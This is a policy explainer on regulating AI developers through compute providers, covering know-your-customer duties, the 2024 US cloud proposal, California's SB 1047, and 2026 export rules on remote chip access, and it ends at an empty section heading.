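# Regulating AI developers through their compute providers: what it reveals and what it discourages

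## What does it mean to regulate AI developers through compute providers?

Regulating AI developers through compute providers means placing legal duties on the companies that supply computing power so that a government can learn about, or restrict, the organisations that use it to build AI. A compute provider makes large-scale computing power available to others, usually by renting access to chips in its data centres. An AI developer trains or adapts AI models, on rented chips or its own. A government may require providers to check who their customers are, record what they use, report certain customers or jobs, or turn some customers away. The US Commerce Department proposed such customer checks for cloud companies in 2024. In November 2026, its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that serve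 Chinese-owned companies, among others.

### Chips, data centres and tenants

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, which engineers first designed to draw images. They suit AI because they perform enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Operators mount several in one computer, link the computers into a cluster, and house clusters in data centres that supply power and cooling.

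Developers use this hardware mainly for training and inference. Training runs a model over a vast body of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. A training run takes far more computation than one answer, but models produce a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference took up most AI compute worldwide. The balance can differ inside a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. If 2024 is a guide, most of the research and training half went to experiments rather than final training runs. High spending on cloud compute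 is therefore weak evidence that a developer is training a very large model.

The amount of computation in a job is fairly easy to estimate by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the time they ran, and the fraction of peak speed they actually reached. Lawmakers use such totals to set compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which a legal duty applies. The best known is 10^26 operations in training, from the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed to reach that threshold. Assuming a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, the calculation gives closer to 40,000 chips. A provider would notice a customer of either size.

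The usual rental arrangement is infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS)*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a service that gives the customer processing, storage and networks on which to run arbitrary software, while the provider keeps control of the underlying infrastructure. This division of control causes much of the difficulty in using providers as informants, because the customer decides what the machines do. Someone who only types questions into a finished chatbot is not renting infrastructure in this sense.

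Some customers buy computing capacity through a reseller, a company that buys it from a provider and sells it on, and never deal with the data centre's owner. Nearly all of them work by remote access, using the chips over a network without taking possession of them, so a rule on shipping chips does not by itself cover these customers.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips. Some companies fit more than one category. SpaceX has its own AI lab and now rents out part of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. Google therefore develops AI, rents compute to rival developers and rents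 compute from another company.

### Why regulators look to the provider

Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons for governing AI through its hardware. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. Chips are excludable because their owner can stop others from using them, whereas no one can control a dataset or algorithm once it has been copied. Computation is quantifiable, and a handful of companies dominate the supply chain that makes the chips.

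Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These are shares of chips owned, not of the rental market, and some of the chips are never rented out. Still, few firms could host a very large training run for somebody else, and each typically serves several developers, so a regulator who works through the providers has fewer firms to deal with.

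Providers also have useful records already. They bill for chips by the hour, so they know how much each customer has used without reading any code or data. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its proposal on this fact and adds that rented compute is easier to control than exported hardware. A seller can't recall an exported chip or control how it is used, but a provider can cut off a remote customer at any time.

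The weakness of this approach is that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, as Sastry and colleagues themselves stressed, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Some small, specialised models raise serious concerns, for example about biological weapons, and Egan and Heim accepted that their scheme would miss them. They thought a threshold low enough to catch every such model would overwhelm the government with information and burden the whole industry.

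### Banks, airlines and other intermediaries

States have long used private companies to help regulate others. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary to the usual two parties, the regulator and the target of the rule. The intermediary may monitor the target, help carry out the rule or advise the regulator. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines an older legal idea that partly overlaps with this one. It asks when the law should hold private parties liable because they could have disrupted someone else's misconduct by withholding their cooperation. A cloud company can withhold its cooperation by switching off the chips a customer uses.

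Proposals to regulate AI developers through compute providers most often copy the rules for banks. Banks must carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish and record who a customer is before or while the bank serves them. The US rule, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to have a written program. The bank must obtain a name, address and identification number before it opens an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person. It must then verify enough of this information to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, check the customer against government lists of suspected terrorists, and keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes. The program must also specify when the bank should refuse an account, close one or file a suspicious activity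 report. The 2024 US proposal for cloud companies also copied the name "customer identification program".

Airlines, unlike banks, now use little judgement of their own when they screen passengers. They used to compare passengers with watch lists themselves, until a 2004 statute moved the task to the government. Under the resulting programme, airlines send passenger details to the US Transportation Security Administration, which does the matching and sends back an instruction about the boarding pass (TSA, 2008). A compute provider could hand over customer names in the same way. But no agency has a watch list of dangerous training runs, so a duty that goes beyond names has to rely on the provider's own assessment, as a bank's duty to spot suspicious activity does.

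Banking regulation has a mixed record. Egan and Heim write that US regulators left the reporting rules unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and that banks largely ignored them until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Reporting and evasion then both rose sharply. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller sums, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide a large project among several providers, each of which would see only a job below the threshold. Compliance is also expensive. One estimate Egan and Heim cite puts the cost of financial-crime compliance to US institutions at $40.7 billion in 2022. They expected a compute scheme to cost far less because it would affect few providers and customers, but that depends on a high threshold and would not hold for a rule covering every foreign account.

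### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues divided what a provider might do into four roles. As a securer, it protects the AI systems on its premises, for example by helping to stop thieves from copying a model's parameters. This role shields the developer and gives the government no information about what the developer is building.

As a record keeper, the provider stores high-level data on how much compute each customer used. If officials suspected that a developer had trained a model above the threshold without reporting it, they could check those records.

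A verifier goes further by checking what developers say. If a developer says it used its chips to train several small models, none of which triggers a reporting duty, the provider compares that statement with the pattern of use and flags any mismatch. Identity checks are also part of this role, and they have already entered export law. A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) made certain chip exports conditional on the recipient running "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users.

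A compute provider has the most power in the role of enforcer. It might withhold the compute for a very large training run until the developer proves it has notified the government, or cut off a customer's access for breaking the rules.

Heim and colleagues proposed all this to complement rules on developers, not replace them. I think the verifier role requires such rules, because a provider cannot check a developer's declaration unless the developer is obliged to make one.

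Sometimes the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, as with Google and its own lab, or Amazon and Anthropic. Both then profit from rapid progress, and Heim and colleagues warned that they may have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggested outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme, and in the longer run, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

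### The provider as a proxy

A government that regulates AI developers through compute providers wants to know about a developer and its models, but the provider's information is about an account, the chips it used and the number of hours it used them. Four conditions must hold for this information to tell the government what it wants to know.

1. The developer uses a provider that the rule covers. A company training on its own chips, or renting from a provider beyond the rule's reach, generates no report. Heim and colleagues would close part of this gap by counting a company's internal use as provision.
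2. The provider knows who the customer is. A shell company or a reseller can stand between them.
3. The provider can tell what the compute is for. Egan and Heim conceded that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, since training and inference both use chips intensively and some providers sell "confidential" services that block their own view of customer data.
4. The regulator can act on the report. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found no explicit US authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might later misuse. The emergency powers behind the proposed customer checks did not reach domestic developers at all.

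All four conditions must hold, so moderate weaknesses in each add up quickly. As a hypothetical example, if each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two-thirds of the time (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66).

In practice, failures are unlikely to be independent, because a developer with something to hide will use an obscure reseller, a shell company and a misleading job description together. A famous laboratory meets the first two conditions almost trivially. OpenAI, for example, reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*), and both its compute providers and the government know who it is. For developers like this, a provider's report is useful mainly as a check on what they say about themselves. Discovering an unknown developer is harder because of the four conditions.

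### Three purposes

How much a failed condition matters depends on the rule's aim, and governments have used customer checks to pursue at least three aims.

One aim is to stop cyber abuse, where foreign hackers rent servers and launch attacks from them. These attacks may use little compute and have nothing to do with AI, so a rule with this aim has to cover ordinary accounts, and limiting it to customers above a compute threshold would defeat its purpose. The 2024 US proposal therefore extended identity checks to all foreign customers of US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers. Critics said checks this broad would be ineffective against cyber threats, harm privacy and hurt American competitiveness, and Heim and colleagues left them out of their own scheme.

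Another aim is to deny advanced chips to rival states. For this, the provider must find out who ultimately owns the customer, while the exact computing job matters less. BIS (2026) described its November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule applies where a data centre provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

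The third aim is to oversee the most capable models, whoever builds them. Providers have to do the most for this aim, because they must identify the customer and have some idea of whether the chips are training a model and how large it is. Oversight also has to cover domestic customers, since many of the leading developers are American.

Egan and Heim hoped that a single KYC scheme could serve both export control and oversight, and the same identity records would help with both. But the two aims require different coverage. A rule that applies only above 10^26 operations would not cover a hacker who rents one server. A licence rule could keep every restricted chip from Chinese companies without giving the US government any new information about training runs in California. A complete register of foreign cloud customers would also leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, because they are American companies.

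## What have reporting rules asked providers to collect?

Two American texts set out in detail what a compute provider might have to collect about AI developers. One is a rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 for companies that rent out infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The other is a section of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Neither has taken effect, but they show which facts about a developer a government would and would not have received.

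### From hackers to AI models

The federal proposal began as a measure against foreign hackers, who kept moving from one rented American server to another before investigators could trace them. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not track who their own customers were. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

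Trump issued the order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a national emergency (Federal Register, 2021). That is largely why the checks concerned only foreign customers. The order did not mention AI.

Commerce asked for public advice in September 2021 and received 21 comments. Some commenters warned that skilled hackers would get around the checks. Commerce had not yet proposed a rule when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his order on AI, on October 30, 2023. The order called for two further duties: providers would have to report when a foreign person used their service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers too. The White House told Congress, in *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate*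 (2023), that the order took additional steps under the same cyber emergency. The duty to report AI training therefore fell under a legal framework for dealing with hacking, and the proposed rule had to define the models it covered by their use in cyberattacks.

A different part of Biden's order, which relied on the Defense Production Act, required American developers to report to the government themselves.

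BIS published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency...* (2024), on January 29, 2024. Its two main parts, customer identification and reports on AI training, would have given the government very different information.

### Customer identification

The identity checks applied to any US company or person offering IaaS, whatever the size of the provider or the account. They covered free trials and services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. US resellers counted as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of US providers did not. BIS estimated the number of affected companies at between 25 and 1,837. The upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, though BIS acknowledged that most of them probably do not resell IaaS.

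Each provider needed a written customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it had to obtain:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which the customer would use the service;
- for a company, the jurisdiction where it was organised and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet;
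- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

Providers would start collecting the IP addresses only once the customer began using the account. Banks have to obtain an identification number, but BIS left national identity numbers out because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

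A provider had to verify the identity of the foreign customer and any foreign beneficial owner, using documents, other methods or both, until it formed a "reasonable belief" about who they were, which is also the standard for banks. In its program, the provider also had to state when it would refuse to open an account because it could not verify the customer, when it would restrict or monitor an account while verification was under way, and when it would close one.

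A provider would have had to question every customer to find out which ones were foreign. BIS accepted this when it explained the rule, saying that providers would collect basic details from all prospective customers but verify only the foreign ones. Corporate customers were harder to classify. Any company organised under US law counted as a US person, and a beneficial owner had to be an individual who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. If a widely held foreign company rented chips through an American subsidiary, there might be no individual with a 25% stake. The subsidiary's status would then depend on the meaning of "substantial control", on which BIS invited comments.

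Providers had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, compared with five years after closure for banks.

The duties extended to resellers of computing power. A US reseller could adopt its supplier's identification program by agreement. A foreign reseller had to have its own written program, and the US provider had to make sure it did. If Commerce asked for the reseller's program, the provider had ten days to hand it over. A provider that learned a reseller was not carrying out its program had to take steps to close the account. If the provider knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days.

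Once a year, each provider had to certify its program to Commerce and describe how it verified customers, detected malicious activity, and would detect a reportable AI training run. It also had to report its number of IaaS customers, list all its foreign resellers, and give the number of foreign accounts whose holders it had not verified, with a plan for each account.

The form did not require a list of customers. Providers were to keep customers' names and payment details and make them available if law enforcement asked. Even with full compliance, Commerce would have learned from this half of the rule how many customers a provider had and how it checked them, but not who was building AI.

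Commerce could also exempt a provider from most of these requirements if it ran an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", a set of procedures for spotting warning signs of malicious activity, responding to them and keeping the list of signs up to date. Senior management had to approve and oversee the programme. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with investigators and whether it had joined an industry consortium for sharing threat data. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that was studying how such a consortium might work, pointed out the downsides of customer identification in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*.

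Exempt providers would still have had to report the AI training runs they knew about, but they could have skipped the annual certification, where providers would have explained to Commerce how they detected such runs.

The proposal also let the Secretary of Commerce, after an investigation, prohibit or impose conditions on accounts for a particular foreign person or for people in a particular foreign country. Each measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

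### Reports on AI training

Under the second part, providers would have automatically sent the government information about named customers. A provider would have had to file a report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction, by or for a foreign person, that "results or could result in" the training of a covered model. BIS defined knowledge much as it does in export control. It includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. But this section set no amount of computing power at which a provider had to start asking questions. Whether providers can recognise training at all is a separate problem.

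The definition of a covered model was the least finished part of the rule. A model had to meet two requirements. It had to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern", and it had to have capabilities that could help with malicious cyber activity, from finding software vulnerabilities to social engineering and disinformation. A dual-use foundation model is one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that is useful in many contexts and performs (or could easily be modified to perform) at a high level on tasks that pose a serious security risk. BIS said it would publish the technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed. *Can BIS Control the Cloud*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, called the definition "somewhat circular".

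Until Commerce set its own conditions, Biden's order covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. A provider can at least compare a customer's usage with those figures, even when the model doesn't exist yet and its capabilities can't be tested.

Four worked examples in the rule show how far the duty reached:

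1. A foreign company signs an agreement to train a covered model on a US provider's machines. This is the ordinary case, and the provider reports it.
2. A US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits. If it has reason to believe the foreign company will spend the credits on training a covered model, it has to report the investment.
3. A US company agrees to train a small model for a foreign customer, and changes during training give it reason to think the model will meet the conditions after all. The job becomes reportable at that point.
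4. A US company trains a covered model for a foreign customer on its own equipment in somebody else's building. The company doing the training reports it, and the owner of the building does not.

The provider had 15 days to report. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to its US provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller failed to comply and did not correct the failure, the provider had to suspend service to that reseller.

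Each report had to identify the customer with much the same details as the identity checks, plus the ultimate beneficial owner and, for a company, the place from which the training request came. BIS then wanted the following about the training run:

- an estimate of the number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices, including the main type of AI chip;
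- the policies for storing the trained model's weights (its parameters) securely and controlling access to them;
- any security incident in the past four years that had led to unauthorised access to model weights or source code, or to other major damage.

The report would have covered more than the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, which were all that Biden's order strictly required. Commerce would have learned who was training a model, roughly how large the run was and how well the developer protected the trained model. The form had no field for the training data, the developer's purpose or the results of any safety tests, although BIS could request additional information after receiving a report. BIS estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems low for a form that covers four years of a customer's security incidents.

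The penalties came from IEEPA and applied to both parts of the rule. The maximum civil penalty per violation was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Failing to report a training run that cost the customer $100 million could therefore lead to a $200 million penalty. Wilful violations were crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

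### What was the AI monitoring for?

BIS received 522 comment submissions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Many concerned the definition of a large AI model. Some commenters warned that honest developers would move to non-US providers, and others said they already had measures against abuse and that more would add cost for little benefit. Some wanted Commerce to drop the disclosure requirements, while others asked only that the rule cover fewer products and providers.

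The US-China Business Council, a trade association, argued that customers would be unlikely to give a provider confidential information that it would pass to the US government (USCBC 2024). It also raised a more basic legal objection, that the Stored Communications Act generally forbids such providers from disclosing customer records without legal process. BSA, a software industry group, asked Commerce to implement the two executive orders separately and to avoid criminal penalties.

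Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), broadly supported the identity checks. They found the case for them clear, because lax registration lets hackers rent servers anonymously, which makes them hard to track down. They found no comparable explanation for the AI reports. BIS had not said why monitoring a model's training mattered more than monitoring its use, even though much of the harm depends on how people use it. Hackers also don't need to train a model themselves, and criminals had recently used Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download.

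They also thought the definition was far too broad. They read it as treating any model that could write computer code as potentially capable of malicious cyber activity, and most of the latest language models could already write code in 2024. They advised BIS to set a compute threshold and adjust it over time, but warned that a developer might split its work among several providers to stay below it. They preferred to introduce the identity checks first and delay the AI reports until allied governments had agreed to similar rules, because they expected foreign developers to switch providers otherwise.

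BIS could have defended its focus on training by arguing that providers may have the best chance of noticing that stage, since large training runs are rare and conspicuous, whereas someone can run a downloaded model on a few chips. But BIS did not make that argument, and the data fields suggest it had more than hackers in mind. They include questions about how a developer protects its weights, which make little sense if the developer is the suspected attacker but much more if the worry is that somebody will steal a powerful model from a legitimate company. Without a stated purpose, it is hard to judge whether BIS was asking for too much information, too little or the wrong kind.

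### What became of the proposal

Akin Gump expected a final rule with new obligations for providers, but none seems to have followed. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110. Trump's own 2021 order remained in force. A March 2026 presidential notice on the cyber emergency (Federal Register, 2026) still lists it among the steps taken, and also records that Biden's order was revoked.

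Commerce could still finalize the proposed identity checks for direct customers under the 2021 order. But the order that called for the AI training reports, and specifically for identity checks by foreign resellers, is no longer in force, so reviving either requirement would probably take a new order or a statute.

As of December 2026, there is no sign of a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed and not enacted, although its summary is based on a copy from March 2025. BIS's November 2026 remote-access rule is a separate rulemaking with its own docket number and works through export licences.

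### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, mainly concerned developers of the largest models, but one section covered companies that operate computing clusters. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that could be used to train AI, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that peak would take roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 10^15 operations a second each, but about 40,000 would be enough for a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations. By this count, a provider could have hosted a run above the bill's own compute threshold on a cluster too small for the section to cover. Counting simpler, lower-precision operations would raise each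 chip's peak, so a cluster would need fewer chips to meet the definition.

The duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Initially, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, or one made by adapting such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. A customer that used the same amount of computing power for inference would also have met the test, and the provider would then have had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. The section set no period over which to add up a customer's use.

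This trigger suits a provider better than the federal one because it starts from a quantity on the customer's bill. The provider had to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number. Each time the customer returned for another job of that size, the provider had to validate this information and repeat the assessment. It also had to keep the IP addresses used for access or administration, with dates and times. Corporate customers could give company contact details instead of an individual's.

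Providers would have had to keep appropriate records for seven years of what they did under the section, and give them to California's attorney general on request. They would not have had to report automatically. The attorney general would have needed some reason to ask, so the records would have been more useful for checking a developer the attorney general already knew about than for discovering new ones.

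SB 1047 also required providers to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or operate models under the customer's control. The federal proposal had no direct counterpart to this requirement. The section did not say when providers should use this capability.

The federal proposal covered only foreign customers, so its training reports would have left out every run that an American developer carried out for itself. SB 1047 would have applied to customers of any nationality, but only to the very largest.

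| | Federal proposal: identity checks | Federal proposal: AI training reports | SB 1047: computing clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | US IaaS providers and their resellers; foreign customers of any size | US IaaS providers and their resellers; foreign customers training covered models | Operators of clusters with a peak of at least 10^20 operations a second; customers of any nationality |
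| **Trigger** | Opening or keeping an account | "Knowledge" that a transaction results or could result in training a covered model | Use of enough computing power to train a covered model |
| **Data collected** | Name, address, beneficial owners, payment, contact details, IP addresses and access times | Identity details, number of operations, dates, training practices, chip type, security of weights, past incidents | Identity, business purpose, payment, contact details, IP addresses and access times; whether the customer intends to train a covered model |
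| **Recipient** | Provider keeps customer records for at least two years; Commerce receives an annual certification | Commerce, within 15 days, or 30 days through a foreign reseller | Provider keeps records for seven years; attorney general receives them on request |
| **Penalty** | Civil: $250,000 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal: up to $1 million and 20 years in prison | The same | Civil: up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a cap of $10 million for related violations |

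## What do remote-access licences require?

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider could have trained a large model for a foreign customer as long as it filed a report. A licence requirement is stricter because the transaction is illegal until the government approves it. BIS grants these licences under the Export Administration Regulations, which set out the goods, destinations, users and uses that need one. The regulations were awkward to apply to cloud computing because they cover exports, and BIS had long held that renting out a computer was not an export.

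### The cloud opinions of 2009 and 2014

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud services was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law-firm alert, BIS counted shipping hardware abroad and offering software for download as exports, but not letting foreigners run software on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that nobody could have shipped to China without a licence.

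BIS still had an indirect way to restrict rentals abroad. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that BIS could attach conditions to chip exports, including conditions on who might later use the chips remotely. BIS had not historically used this power, but the 2026 rules use it to restrict renters by controlling the chips. This works only for chips that cross a border or are already abroad.

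### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued a broader rule in its last days. BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with terms that varied by country group.

A company that ran data centres could avoid applying for each shipment if BIS approved it in advance as a "validated end user". According to Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, the rule split this status in two. Companies headquartered in a list of favoured countries could seek a universal authorisation, and others could seek a national one. An operator with universal authorisation could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the United States and 18 close allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.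 It could comply with these limits on location whatever its customers were building.

The rule also controlled the export of weights from closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. This legal duty depended on a fact about the model, which is unusual in export control.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule's changes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another year and a half, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure which parts still applied, because some parts restated older BIS guidance. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule, including the control on model weights, in November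 2026.

### January 2026: chips for China, with conditions

BIS published the next rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), on January 15. It loosened controls on chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. BIS had presumed that it would deny applications to send such chips to China. Under the new rule, it would consider them case by case if the exporter met a set of conditions.

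Some of the conditions protect American buyers. The Federal Register text limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the quantity sold for use in the United States, and production for China may not take factory capacity away from American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before they leave.

Two other conditions concern remote users. The first requires the Chinese recipient to run a KYC check. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers cases where a cloud company rents the chips out. That company must vet its customers and keep out unauthorised parties, particularly those on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries. BIS is therefore relying on a company in China to screen other Chinese companies.

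Under the second condition, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote IaaS users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The 2024 proposal would not have required providers to routinely send Commerce a list of customers, so the licence gives the government more information in this respect. But because the list covers intended users, the recipient has to predict its customers before it has the chips to serve them, and the exporter, who may never deal with those customers, has to report that prediction.

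### November 2026: the chip follows the tenant

The January rule did not address Chinese companies that rented chips in other countries. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to its office or data centre elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated this requirement on May 31. The requirement did not cover a Chinese company that rented chips from a Singaporean owner, because the company never received any chips.

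BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

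The rule uses "super intelligence" where most people would say AI, a term prescribed by an executive order. The term does not limit the rule to systems more capable than humans.

The central provision is an end-use control, so the need for a licence depends on how the goods will be used. An exporter needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to give a company from certain countries access to a significant volume of computing power. The same applies to anyone who moves the chips between foreign countries or transfers them within one. The rule covers both direct access and indirect access, such as renting through a reseller. It also applies to foreign-made equipment that contains American chips, however small a part of the equipment they are.

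"Knowledge" has much the same meaning as in the 2024 proposal, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. BIS also requires chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes finding out whether anyone from the countries concerned owns or controls those customers, even indirectly. But a seller that asks, receives a convincing false answer and has no reason to doubt it probably lacks the knowledge that triggers the duty.

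The control applies to a customer if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and, for these purposes, Hong Kong. It therefore covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company, but not a company that is actually run from Singapore and has no parent, even if some of its shareholders are Chinese. The 2024 proposal relied on identifying individual owners instead. A headquarters is usually easier to identify, but a company can move it or set up a new parent elsewhere.

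### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

A volume of computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. If the chip can work at several precisions, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives:

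989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives roughly 760 chips. It takes far fewer newer chips to reach the threshold. The table uses the speeds Nvidia publishes for calculations in which the chip doesn't skip zeros.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Bits per operation | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 16 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
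| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | about 333 |
| Rubin (2026) | 17,500 | 8 | 140,000 | about 86 |

Nvidia also quotes a higher 4-bit speed for running trained models on Rubin. If that speed counts, the chip's TPP rises to 200,000 and 60 chips are enough, fewer than the 72 in a single Rubin rack.

These numbers are small by the standards of leading AI developers. At 34% of peak speed and 16-bit precision, a cluster at the threshold would need about 12 years to perform the 10^26 operations in Biden's executive order. With 8-bit arithmetic it would need about six. Tan had suggested in May that BIS scrutinise only clusters large enough to train frontier models, but the November rule sets a far lower threshold. It easily covers a deal such as that of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly used around 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. If those were B200s,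 they came to nearly seven times the threshold. Tan judged that many chips enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

TPP measures the chips' computing capacity, whereas a training threshold of 10^26 operations measures total computation over time. A customer with 700 H100s could therefore run them for years and stay below the TPP limit. BIS also doesn't distinguish between training and inference, since it wants to keep these customers from training or running advanced models.

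The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting one customer's chips among three connected buildings. A customer that rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies seems much less likely to trigger the rule, although those chips together would be well over the threshold.

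BIS also leaves unclear whether an operator must add up the use of all its Chinese customers or count each customer separately, because it refers in one place to compute supplied to "companies" and in another to access for "an entity". Ten small Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would trigger the requirement only if they were counted together. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of aggregation to be important subjects for public comments, and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

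### Chips already in place

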